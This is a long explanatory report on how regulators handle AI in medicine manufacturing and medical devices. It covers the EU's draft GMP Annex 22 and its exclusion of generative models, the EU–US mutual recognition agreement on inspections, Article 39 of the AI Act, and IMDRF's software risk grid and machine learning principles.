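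Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, says in the interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that EU inspectorates can already rely on inspections by PIC/S authorities in some circumstances. No treaty obliges them to do so, although one does oblige the EU and the United States to recognise each other's inspections.

### Annex 1: agreed in 2022, explained in 2026

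Annex 1 covers sterile medicines, such as injections, where contamination can cause a fatal infection. Regulators first issued it in 1971 and later updated parts of it without reviewing the whole. They put the full revision out for comment from 20 December 2017 to 20 March 2018. About 140 companies and organisations replied, and the drafting group worked through more than 6,200 lines of comments, according to PIC/S's *Second joint targeted stakeholders' consultation on the revision of Annex 1* (2020).

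The group changed several sections so much that the regulators consulted on them again in 2020. The pandemic pushed the consultation deadline back to 20 July. The final text came out in 2022 and took effect on 25 August 2023, five years and eight months after the first draft.

Inspectors and companies then had to work out what the new annex meant. In January 2024 PIC/S, EMA and WHO set up a joint group to reach a "harmonized interpretation" of it (PIC/S, 2024). The group's document came into force on 28 October 2026, more than three years after factories had to start complying. The three organisations have given no figures for how often inspectors disagreed, but they probably would not have spent nearly three years on a shared interpretation if inspectors had all been reading the text the same way. PIC/S had also adopted a technical interpretation after an earlier revision of Annex 1, which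 Citeline's *PIC/S adopts technical interpretation of revised GMP requirements for sterile products* called "long-awaited".

Cuddy told O'Connell that companies may understand each concept in Annex 1, such as the contamination control strategy, a plan for keeping microbes and particles out of the whole process. But an inspector may find that nobody can explain why the company chose its controls or how they fit together. Smaller companies struggle when they treat the annex as a checklist. Inspectors have to judge whether an explanation is good enough, and two inspectors can disagree while using the same text.

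Annex 22 will probably have the same problem, and it may be worse because inspectors have decades of experience with sterile rooms but very little with neural networks.

### Why AI got its own annex

The rules for software in medicine factories are in Annex 11, on computerised systems. EMA's *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024) records an October 2023 meeting with industry on AI and other digital technology in manufacturing. While revising Annex 11 in 2025, the inspectors decided to put AI in a separate annex. Both texts and a revised Chapter 4, on documentation, were open for comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025. A company that uses AI will need all three, because Annex 11 still governs the surrounding software, including its security, suppliers and audit trail (the automatic log of who changed what).

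A trained model is hard to validate in the way companies usually validate software. Normally a company writes down what a program should do and checks that it does it. A model derives its rules from examples, and no one can read those rules and check them one by one. The draft annex therefore focuses mainly on the test that a finished model must pass before a factory uses it. It uses "should" throughout, which in a GMP guide is close to an obligation, since an inspector will expect a company that does something else to justify it.

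### The draft applied to a vial line

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to AI in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Suppose a factory's staff inspect every glass vial of an injectable medicine and remove those with cracks or floating particles. The company wants to replace these inspectors with a camera and a neural network that accepts or rejects each vial. The network falls within the draft's scope because letting a cracked vial through could harm a patient.

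The company first has to describe the intended use in detail, along with everything the camera may see, including rare variations. It should also divide the possible inputs into subgroups, for example by type of defect or by production site. An expert in the process, not only a data scientist, is responsible for this description, and the company must approve it before testing starts.

The company also has to set acceptance criteria in advance. The draft lists sensitivity (the share of defective vials that the model rejects), specificity (the share of good vials that it accepts) and several other measures as examples. It gives no pass marks, so the company must set its own, which should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Suppose that the staff catch 95% of defective vials of either type, and that the network gets the following test results.

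| Vials in the test | Number | Model rejects | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With particles | 240 | 240 | 100% |
| With cracks | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| All defective vials | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Good vials | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The network does better than the staff overall, with 98% against 95%, but worse on cracks. A company that had set no separate criterion for cracks would not have to count this as a failure. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups but does not clearly require the "no decrease" rule to hold in each, so inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether to insist on that or accept the overall figure.

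The subgroups also have to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence". If the network catches 54 of 60 cracked vials, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. To show with 95% confidence that the network catches at least 99% of cracks, the company would need to test 299 cracked vials with no misses. (If the true rate were 99%, the chance of catching all of *n* vials would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5% at 299.) A good production line may yield few cracked vials in a year, and the draft annex advises against generating test data artificially.

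The test vials must also be new to the model. The company should either collect them after training has finished or set them aside before it begins, under access control and with no copies elsewhere. Photographs of one cracked vial from two angles should not be split between the training and test data, because the model might learn to recognise the vial instead of the crack. Staff who have seen the test data should not help to train the model. If a small company can't avoid this, those staff may work on training only with a colleague who has not seen the data. The company should also record how many times it has used the test data. If a developer keeps testing and adjusting the model on the same vials, the model gradually fits those vials, and its score rises without it getting better at judging new ones.

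The section on explainability requires the system to record which features of an image led to each decision. For a camera, a heat map can mark the pixels that most influenced the decision. If the network rejects cracked vials because of the crack, the map highlights the crack. If all the cracked vials in the training set happened to come from a tray with a scratched rim, the map may highlight the rim instead. The reviewer should then refuse to approve the test, even if the system scored well, because the score alone would not reveal this problem.

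Under the draft annex, the system should also log a confidence score for each decision. Where the score is very low, the company should consider having the model mark the vial "undecided" instead of guessing. A person could then look at the vial.

Once the line is running, the company has to evaluate whether each change calls for a retest, including changes to the vials, such as a new glass supplier. It should also monitor the model's performance and check whether the images still resemble those it was tested on. The draft annex gives deteriorating lighting as an example of a change to watch for.

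### When a person makes the final decision

Under the draft, a company can test a model less if the model advises and a person decides, but it has to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task. The company should keep records of the person's reviews. If the process is critical and the model has had little testing, the person may have to check every output.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case in which reviewing outputs one at a time missed a pattern of errors. A client of Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, used an AI tool to grade the risk of deviations, which are departures from a factory's normal procedure. Each grade looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A later review by site showed that the tool had always graded one site's deviations low or medium, though some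 should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the tool found none of the words it associated with danger.

The draft's rules on monitoring inputs would probably have caught this sooner, because packaging reports were plainly outside the tool's training data. The rule on human review would not have caught it if the company had applied the rule to only one output at a time. Bhandari thinks most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

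### Why the draft excludes generative models

The draft covers only models that are both static, meaning their parameters stay fixed in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning, models whose output varies and generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For non-critical work, companies may use generative AI if a qualified person is responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

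The case for the exclusion follows from the rest of the draft. A test provides evidence only about the version of the model that was tested. If the model keeps learning, the version running in June is no longer the one that passed in January. If the model can give different answers to the same question, a correct answer in the test does not guarantee a correct one later.

Language models pose problems beyond varying answers. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that four of the draft's controls are hard to apply to them. A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its own answer is more generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. The probability it assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true. And a supplier that hosts the model may update it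 without the factory noticing.

Drapeau still doubts the exclusion will last, and thinks it matters less than people suppose. Factories already depend on people, who also give different answers on different days. Under GMP, factories handle this by training and monitoring them and making a named person responsible. Drapeau would therefore qualify a specific person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and would start again if any of these changed. This works best for errors the person can see, such as an invented reference, and less well for omissions, as Bhandari's client found out. Drapeau also admits that people tend to trust a system that writes fluently too readily.

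The draft annex excludes language models by name, even though an operator can make a model's output nearly repeatable by setting it always to choose the likeliest next word. The draft does not mention agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. Most agents run on language models, so the exclusion presumably applies to them.

### Industry's objections

The consultation on Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) submitted some of the most detailed. It asked the drafters to allow adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications wherever a company can justify them with a risk assessment. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, since ICH's guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree, and recommended a graduated scheme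 like the one in the FDA's 2025 draft.

ISPE's complaint about the word "critical" is hard to answer. Everything in the annex depends on whether a use has a "direct impact" on patients, product or data, a phrase it does not define. Suppose a language model finds and summarises earlier deviations for an investigator, who then decides whether to release a batch. The summary could mislead the investigator, but a human still makes the decision. One inspector might call the impact direct and another indirect, and the company would not know which until the inspection.

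ISPE's other general criticism was that the drafters should state what regulators want to see and let companies decide how to achieve it. It proposed cutting most of the rules on keeping test data separate and stating only the principle. That would make the annex last longer, since methods change quickly. It would also leave more to each inspector's judgment, and experience with Annex 1 shows that it can take a long time to resolve the resulting questions. It is also unclear whether industry as a whole wants less detail. According to EMA, trade associations asked for templates, checklists and worked examples at a meeting with the agency in February 2026, and regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. Many of the comments on Annex 22 asked for a new section on training data and bias, which the draft covers only briefly, though it has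 two sections on test data.

### The workshop and the new target date

The drafting group responded to objections to the exclusion by asking for evidence. On 30 June 2026 EMA held an open workshop with experts from industry, universities and regulators, and the drafting group met in private the next day. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists Ib Alstrub of the Danish medicines agency as the group's rapporteur, and a speaker from the European drug makers' association EFPIA for the first topic, how the annex could admit adaptive and probabilistic models.

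Most of the questions concerned guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or flag bad output. EMA asked how reliably they stop invented data, what evidence would prove it, and how they stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, according to its page on the event, *Good manufacturing practice*. The page describes the guardrails as part of a proposed risk-based approach.

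A month before the workshop, Cuddy told O'Connell that the group would decide whether to judge models by their impact on product quality and patients, and by how far a company can reduce the risk, instead of by type. If it made this change, the vial classifier would face much the same rules as now. A language model that drafts an investigation report might become acceptable with strong enough controls, but one that releases batches on its own would probably still not be allowed.

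The reassessment has caused some delay. In February 2026 EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, and its inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Minutes from June put publication in early 2027, the latest date EMA has given. The companion texts have slipped as well. The previous edition of EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, for 2025 to 2027, set a target of the first quarter of 2026 for the revised Chapter 4, and the current plan has moved it to the fourth.

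Early 2027 looks optimistic, because it would mean publishing about 18 months after the draft, and Annex 1 took more than four years. If the inspectors did not settle the text at their meeting of 25–26 November 2026, their next regular one is on 9–11 March 2027, though they can hold extra meetings online. The Commission would then have to publish much faster than it did with Annex 19. And if the group replaces the exclusion with conditions for generative AI, companies will not have had a chance to comment on them. When the drafters of Annex 1 rewrote large parts of their text, the regulators held a second consultation, which, together with the pandemic, added years. Keeping the exclusion and promising a later revision would be quicker.

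### American inspectors and the AI Expert Circle

Cuddy said at a conference in April 2026 that two FDA staff members serve on the Annex 22 drafting group, according to a summary by Potter in *Innovating Regulation* that the agencies did not vet. Drapeau describes the FDA and the British regulator as observers. Either way, the FDA has followed the text closely. An FDA representative attended every meeting of EMA's inspectors' group in 2025, and Kathleen Sinninger of the FDA chairs PIC/S for 2026 and 2027. Cuddy also said that the draft broadly matches the ten principles that EMA and the FDA published in January 2026.

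Even so, the annex is not US law. The FDA inspects factories under US regulations, which have no section on AI. In April 2026, while the drafters of Annex 22 were still sorting comments, the FDA sent a company a warning letter with a separate subsection on AI, because the company had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit, Drapeau reports. The FDA cited an ordinary GMP rule that long predates such tools. At the April conference, Adam Fisher of the FDA called for ICH to work on process modelling, which would cover AI models that predict how a manufacturing process behaves. If ICH produced a text, the FDA could reissue it as its own guidance.

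PIC/S has begun preparing inspectors before the annex is final. Its 2025 seminar in Hong Kong covered AI, and a 2026 seminar for overseas inspectors covered the draft annex and reliance on other authorities' inspections, particularly in Asia, according to PIC/S. EMA plans its own training on Annexes 11 and 22 between 2026 and 2028. For Annex 1, by contrast, the joint group on interpretation first met five months after the rules took effect. Inspectors trained on the draft may have to unlearn some of it, particularly on generative AI, but they will have discussed the difficult cases with one another.

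At its meeting in Istanbul on 2–3 November 2026, the PIC/S Committee supported setting up an Expert Circle on AI, GMP Publishing reported. Expert circles are standing groups in which inspectors from different countries train together and compare methods. One existing circle covers the monitoring of side effects. It has a working group on AI and pairs its training with joint visits, in which inspectors from three countries observe inspections in each country, according to PIC/S's *Expert Circle on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices*. That working group had 18 to 24 months to prepare a single training meeting. If the new circle starts early in 2027 and works at the same pace, its first meeting would fall between mid-2028 and early 2029, a year or more after the date EMA now hopes to publish Annex 22.

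## Mutual recognition: the EU–US agreement on factory inspections

An agreement between the EU and the United States obliges each to accept the other's inspection findings for most medicine factories in the other's territory. The two signed the first version in 1998, but it was not fully working until July 2019. Inspectors in many countries may soon work from the same annex on AI, but sharing the annex does not oblige them to accept one another's findings.

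### From 1998 to 2019

The 1998 agreement included a medicines annex under which each side would recognise the other's GMP inspections. The two sides never fully implemented the annex, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). They sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even when the factory had a strong record.

US law seems to have been part of the problem. Congress did not authorise the FDA to recognise foreign regulators' inspections until 2012, and then only if the FDA judged those regulators capable of meeting US requirements, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office. A law passed that year let the FDA share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments without the company's prior written consent. Inspection reports are full of such details, and a report with them blacked out is of little use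 to another inspector.

Negotiations on a new annex ran from May 2014 to January 2017, according to slides from AFDO (2020), an association of food and drug officials. In September 2014, at the EU's invitation, the FDA began observing the audits in which EU states check one another's inspectorates.

The new annex, in the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017*, set two deadlines for the FDA. Recognition would start on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had cleared eight national authorities by then. The annex would lapse if the FDA had not assessed all 28 by 15 July 2019, provided that the authorities had sent their papers on time. The FDA cleared the first eight on 1 November 2017. It cleared Germany on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July, four days before the deadline.

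### How each side tested the other

The EU had to assess only the FDA. It audited the agency, compared US and EU legal requirements, and finished in mid-2017. The FDA had to assess 28 authorities, because each EU state runs its own inspectorate under the common rules.

The FDA first observed an audit of the national authority, including one of the authority's factory inspections. The auditors used 78 indicators based on the ones that PIC/S uses to assess its members. The authority then sent the FDA the audit report, four inspection reports, its inspectors' training files, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of the factories it oversees. The FDA judged this material against seven criteria, such as whether the authority has enough resources and whether its inspectors can spot practices that may harm patients. The FDA did not require procedures identical to its own.

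Each assessment could take up to 70 days after translation, and the FDA had two teams, so assessing all 28 authorities could take up to 980 days, or about two years and eight months.

The FDA cleared some authorities only in part. Malta's clearance excludes sterile medicines, and Slovakia's covers only certain active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The FDA requires each authority to be audited every five to six years and may observe the audits. Either side can suspend an authority it no longer trusts.

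Under the annex, accepting a report means relying on its "factual findings". If a Spanish inspector finds that a factory skipped a sterility test, the FDA accepts that finding but decides for itself how to respond. An EU statement of non-compliance also means that the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU, whereas an FDA warning letter is only advisory. Each side can refuse a report if it gives a reason, such as inconsistencies in the report, and can still send its own inspectors after notifying the other.

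### How many inspections the agreement saved

European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 (US federal fiscal years end in September), more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023, according to GAO. According to the FDA's own report for 2019, quoted in *MRA*, the agency avoided 25% of its routine inspections in the EU that year.

GAO's country figures suggest that the agreement reduced FDA inspections in the EU, but they don't show by how much. Between 2019 and 2023, FDA inspections fell by 71% in Germany, from 69 to 20, and by 36% across all foreign countries. They rose from 29 to 37 in Switzerland, whose own agreement with the FDA took effect only in 2023. But they fell by 53% in Canada, which has no such agreement, so the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors probably explain part of the German drop.

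The latest figures conflict. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for 2025 counts 61 inspections by partner regulators, down from 198 the year before, which was the most until then, according to RAPS's *FDA's drug quality report notes significant uptick*. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, which goes to Congress, counts 392 recognised routine inspections for 2025, 368 of them under the EU and 24 under the United Kingdom. The report to Congress also covers animal drugs and more biological products, but these seem unlikely to account for a sixfold gap. Reliance on partners fell by about two-thirds in 2025 if the first report is right, but may have doubled if the report to Congress is.

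The FDA still made 199 routine inspections in the EU that year. Some were of medical device makers, which the agreement does not cover. FDA officials told GAO they also inspect when a European report has the wrong scope, an informant has raised a concern, or a case may go to court. Sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste are drugs in the United States but cosmetics in Europe, so European medicine inspectors don't cover them. The FDA can ask a European authority to inspect on its behalf, but the authority may not have the staff to do so in time.

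The agreement also frees importers in the EU from retesting medicines made and tested in the United States, as long as each batch comes with a certificate. This exemption took effect only on 11 July 2019 because, under the annex, the FDA first had to recognise every member state's authority.

### Extensions since 2019

The two sides extended the agreement to animal medicines on 30 May 2023, when the FDA cleared 16 national authorities. The FDA finished clearing the rest on 29 May 2026, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). This took three years even though the method and most of the people were already in place.

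The annex also allows, but does not require, each side to use the other's inspections in third countries such as India and China. The FDA started doing this in March 2020, when its inspectors could not travel. It used about 30 of these inspection reports in 2021 and fewer than five in 2023, since European inspectors were also travelling less. The EU started on 1 October 2025, after a pilot. Its national authorities now decide case by case whether an FDA inspection lets them postpone their own while they review an application.

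Vaccines and medicines made from human plasma have been the hardest to add. The annex required the two sides to consider including them by July 2022. The FDA decided to reconsider the question in July 2025, and in June 2026 EMA still listed both as outside the agreement.

### A treaty, a voluntary scheme and a single audit

The 1970 Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, the treaty that came before PIC/S, began among members of the European Free Trade Association, including Switzerland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It later stopped growing because its EU members could not admit new countries. Under EU law, only the European Commission could conclude a binding agreement of this kind with countries outside the EU. PIC/S avoided the problem because it is an arrangement between authorities and needs no treaty.

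PIC/S has guidance on using another regulator's inspection to judge a foreign factory on paper, but members don't have to follow it. During the pandemic, the FDA got less from this voluntary arrangement than from its agreement with the EU. It could substitute an EU report for its own inspection, but it used reports from other PIC/S members only together with other information. It had to assess each of those reports individually, which took a lot of work. One three-page report from a regulator without a recognition agreement had too little detail to use.

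The Medical Device Single Audit Program uses private auditors instead of having regulators inspect for one another. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly approve the auditing organisations. One of these visits a manufacturer and checks its quality system against an international standard and each country's additional rules. Every regulator receives the same report and decides how to use it. Canada requires the audit for most devices that need a licence, while the FDA accepts it in place of most routine inspections.

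The company with the chest-scan software could use one audit for the United States, Japan and Brazil, but not for Germany. The auditor would check how the company controls design changes, chooses suppliers and handles complaints. The audit would not establish whether the software finds tumours, and each regulator would still decide that for itself.

The EU–US agreement similarly covers factory inspections but leaves each regulator to make its own decisions on drug approval. In 2025, the FDA used 69 inspections by partner regulators to evaluate factories named in pending drug applications, more than in any earlier year. These helped it decide whether to send its own inspectors before approval. Aviation's bilateral safety agreements also cover the approval of designs.

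In each of these cases, regulators had comparable rules before they relied on one another's inspections. Even with similar rules, the EU and the United States needed seven years after the 2012 law to finish checking that the people applying those rules were competent.

### What recognition would mean for AI in a factory

Under the agreements now in use, one regulator's assessment of an AI validation file has no formal standing with another. A company that has convinced the FDA that its model can identify low-risk trial patients must convince the EMA separately. The EU–US agreement can cover AI in factories indirectly, though, because an inspector may examine a model during an ordinary inspection.

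Suppose the factory with the camera that checks vials is in Spain and sells to the United States. A Spanish inspector reads the model's test records and reports what they contain. The FDA would normally accept those facts and judge them under US rules. If the report does not mention the camera, the FDA learns nothing about it. The FDA can ask the Spanish authority for another inspection and specify the issues to examine, and the authority has 15 days to reply. If the authority declines, the FDA can inspect the factory itself.

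The 2017 annex to the agreement lists the "current version" of the EU's GMP guide among the rules it covers, so the guide's Annex 22 should come under the agreement without new negotiations once the Commission publishes it. But FDA inspectors at an Ohio factory that exports to Spain apply US regulations, and they could find the factory in good order without recording whether staff had kept the test images separate from the training images, as the draft of Annex 22 requires. The Spanish authority would then have to request another inspection, send its own inspectors or do without the information.

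The seven criteria for recognising an authority require trained inspectors but do not mention software or AI. If Annex 22 appears in early 2027, a full round of audits under it would not end until 2032 or 2033, so the FDA could not see every EU authority audited on it before then.

### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own provision for recognition. Developers can check many high-risk systems themselves, but some need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to test products. Article 39 allows bodies from outside the EU to do this work if their country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

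Article 39 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act did not change it, as shown by the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 39*. The Act's preamble links this kind of recognition to the EU's commitments under World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*.

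A Canadian body authorised under Article 39 would test the chest-scan software against the EU's rules, not Canada's. The company could hire a tester closer to home, but a Canadian approval would still not be valid in Germany.

No agreement under Article 39 appears to be in use. The closest is a memorandum between the EU and Canada, which Mondaq's *AI Watch* (2026) reported in January. The two sides committed only to exploring how to make it easier to recognise each other's conformity assessments for high-risk AI. In its resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), the European Parliament asked the Commission for structured co-operation between regulators on AI. Such co-operation could lead to recognition, but it does not require either side to accept the other's certificates.

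In a text on the 2026 amendments, the Council of the EU acknowledged that member states were late in setting up their systems for assessing AI. Until European notified bodies have certified some high-risk systems under the Act, the EU will have little practical experience for judging whether a Canadian body assesses such systems equally well.

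## Medical devices: IMDRF and the machine learning principles

Device regulators needed a way to rank software by risk before they could agree on much about AI. Older device rules rank a product largely by physical features, such as how far it enters the body or how much energy it delivers, but a program on an ordinary hospital computer has none of these. In September 2014 IMDRF published a risk grid for such software, and regulators in Europe, Australia, the Americas and the Gulf have since used it in their own texts, mostly with changes. In January 2025 IMDRF adopted ten principles for machine learning that three of its members had written in 2021.

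### The 2014 grid

IMDRF was three years old when it published the grid. Its predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force, began in 1992 and included device makers alongside regulators. In 2011 the regulators replaced it with IMDRF, where only regulators make decisions, though companies still sit in working groups. According to the National Law Review (2014), an FDA official led the software group, which included regulators from seven other countries as well as industry associations and some companies.

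In December 2013 the group defined "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. The chest-scan software qualifies, but the program that drives the scanner does not. IMDRF published its ranking method on 18 September 2014 in *Software as a Medical Device*, known by its document number, N12. To rank its software, a company considers how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is for.

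A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy matters mainly to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment can prevent lasting harm. Slower, more predictable conditions are non-serious. The software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives clinical management" if it helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment, or identifies who needs attention first. It "informs" if its output triggers no near-term action.

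| What the software does | In a critical condition | In a serious condition | In a non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | Category IV | Category III | Category II |
| Drives clinical management | Category III | Category II | Category I |
| Informs clinical management | Category II | Category I | Category I |

Lung cancer threatens life and often needs major treatment, so it counts as critical. The chest-scan software flags suspicious areas for a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis, so it drives clinical management and falls into category III. If hospitals acted on its result without a radiologist, it would move up to category IV, the highest. The boundary is not always clear. IMDRF lists detecting a disease under "treat or diagnose" and identifying early signs of one under "drive clinical management", and software that flags possible tumours arguably does both.

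The software's category does not depend on the technology inside it. IMDRF considered factors such as the transparency of the inputs important for safety but left them out of the grid. A neural network and a simple scoring formula with the same purpose therefore fall into the same category, which is probably one reason regulators later wanted separate principles for AI.

### How regulators changed the grid

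The working group's original plan was more ambitious. In March 2014, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014) proposed risk categories with "corresponding controls" for regulators to build into their own classifications. After a consultation that closed on 31 May, the final text replaced "controls" with "considerations" and described the grid of risk categories as "not a regulatory classification". Members with different device laws could presumably accept a shared vocabulary more easily than shared controls.

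The EU's 2017 device regulation includes a rule for software, Rule 11, which sets the class mainly by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. In October 2019 the EU's co-ordination group of national device authorities published guidance that matched the grid to the EU's classes. Category IV became class III, category III became class IIb, and categories I and II both became class IIa. The chest-scan software would be in class IIb. Class IIa requires a certificate from an outside body, so even category I software needs one.

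Australia started from the same grid as Germany but kept the categories apart in rules that took effect on 25 February 2021. Software that makes a diagnosis itself is in class III, IIb or IIa, depending on how serious the disease is. Software that gives a health professional information for a diagnosis is one class lower in each case. A program that helps a doctor assess ordinary acne would therefore be in class I in Australia, with no outside certificate needed, but in class IIa in Germany.

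Other regulators took less from it. In guidance of December 2019, Canada used IMDRF's two factors to explain how its existing rules apply to software, but did not change the rules. FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), its guidance on clinical evaluation, describes the grid, but the agency still assigns a device's class under its own system. Saudi Arabia's regulator, the SFDA, adopted the IMDRF text with a notice that the principles are considerations, not SFDA regulatory requirements. Brazil adopted the EU's software rule in 2022, so it received a version that the EU had already altered.

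Drafting the grid took a little over three years, if the FDA's July 2011 draft guidance on mobile medical apps counts as the first national text. Adoption took longer. The EU's guidance came five years after the grid, and Australia's binding rules took effect more than six years after it.

IMDRF publishes reports in which each authority rates its own adoption of every document. "Implemented" means the authority follows all the relevant elements, and "partly implemented" means it has modified the document or applies it to fewer products. In the latest report, IMDRF (2026), eight of 14 authorities rate the grid as implemented and six as partly implemented. The eight include Saudi Arabia, which calls the grid a set of considerations, and the EU, which merged two categories. The United States reported partial implementation in IMDRF (2024), full implementation in IMDRF (2025) and partial implementation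 again in 2026, although the text of the grid had not changed. The ratings show roughly which authorities have adopted a document, but they are little help in judging whether a company can rely on it.

IMDRF left the grid unchanged when it returned to the subject. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) also covers software inside hardware devices, and lists features that a maker should describe, such as the intended patients, the users and how the software will change. The final text states that it supplements the grid without replacing it, a clarification that the European drug makers' association, EFPIA (2024), had requested. The grid is still a common reference for industry. APACMed (2025), a report from the association of device makers in Asia and the Pacific, uses both documents to compare the region's software rules.

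### Ten principles from three regulators

On 27 October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles for "good machine learning practice", a phrase modelled on good manufacturing practice. In the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the regulators named IMDRF among the bodies that could take the work further.

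IMDRF released its own draft on 1 July 2024. Al-Faruque (2024), in *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators*, called the principles identical to the 2021 ones. The final version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025), or N88, is dated 27 January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called it "practically identical" to the 2021 list. The headings are close, but some of the text beneath them changed.

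| | Principle | Main change between 2021 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand the intended use and involve several kinds of expert throughout | Intended use moves into the heading |
| 2 | Use good software engineering, device design and security practices | Adds usability, traceability and reproducibility |
| 3 | Use data that represent the intended patients | Adds geographical location and medical condition |
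| 4 | Keep training data independent of test data | Adds that outside validation is proportionate to risk |
| 5 | Choose reference standards that fit the purpose | Replaces "best available methods" and adds a documented rationale |
| 6 | Suit the model to the data and the intended use | Adds the choice of model to its design |
| 7 | Assess the human and the AI together | No longer limited to models with a "human in the loop"; adds overreliance and misuse |
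| 8 | Test under clinically relevant conditions | Almost none |
| 9 | Give users clear, essential information | Adds benefits, risks and the timing of updates |
| 10 | Monitor models in use and manage retraining | Ties monitoring to risk; no longer mentions continual training |

The fourth principle is one of the easiest to break by accident. A company should not put one scan of a patient in the training data and another scan of the same patient in the test data. IMDRF also lists the hospital and the way it acquires data as sources of dependence between the two sets. Suppose the chest-scan company collects 1,000 scans from a cancer centre, 600 of them with tumours, and 1,000 from a general hospital, 50 of them with tumours. The two hospitals use different scanners. A model could learn only to recognise the cancer centre's scanner and flag every scan from it. It would catch 600 of the 650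 scans with tumours (92%) and wrongly flag 400 of the 1,350 without tumours (30%).

If the company picked its test scans at random from this pool, the model would look like a crude but working tumour detector, even if no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. It would be useless at a third hospital. The company could discover this by testing the model on scans from one or more hospitals left entirely out of training.

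The fifth principle concerns how the company knows which scans really show a tumour. If three radiologists vote on each scan, the test measures how well the model agrees with radiologists, and a model that finds a tumour all three missed is marked wrong. A biopsy is more reliable, but doctors take biopsies only from patients they already suspect of having a tumour, so a test based on biopsies alone would leave out the tumours that nobody noticed. Following patients for two years would catch many of those but delay the results. IMDRF does not choose among such methods, but the company has to document the reasons for its choice and the limits of the method.

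Under the seventh principle, the company has to test radiologists working with the software as well as the software alone. A model that finds 95% of tumours may still do harm if radiologists stop looking carefully at the scans it does not flag. The 2021 version applied only where a model had a human in the loop. IMDRF dropped that condition and added a device's degree of autonomy to the list of things to consider. This is probably the most substantial change to the ten principles.

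IMDRF also added a passage on generative AI to the introduction. A device maker that builds on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) does not control that model's origins. IMDRF concedes that demonstrating such a device's performance may be a more fundamental challenge, but offers no method for doing so.

### What the extra 39 months achieved

The final IMDRF text came out 39 months after the 2021 list. The draft took 32 months to appear, and consultation and revision took another seven. In those 32 months the working group also produced a glossary of machine learning terms, published in 2022. Even so, 32 months is a long time to spend on a list that was almost finished at the start. By comparison, ICH's guideline on mathematical models, M15, was new and took about three years.

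The main gain was that more regulators accepted the principles. The FDA, the MHRA and Canada's regulator wrote the 2021 list, and the members that accepted the 2025 one include China, the EU, Japan, Russia and South Korea. According to IMDRF (2025), the FDA and the MHRA chair the working group, so they oversaw the adoption of their own text. Japan or South Korea can now cite a document from a forum to which it belongs, and may find that easier than citing an American one. The FDA's page, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, now directs readers to the IMDRF version.

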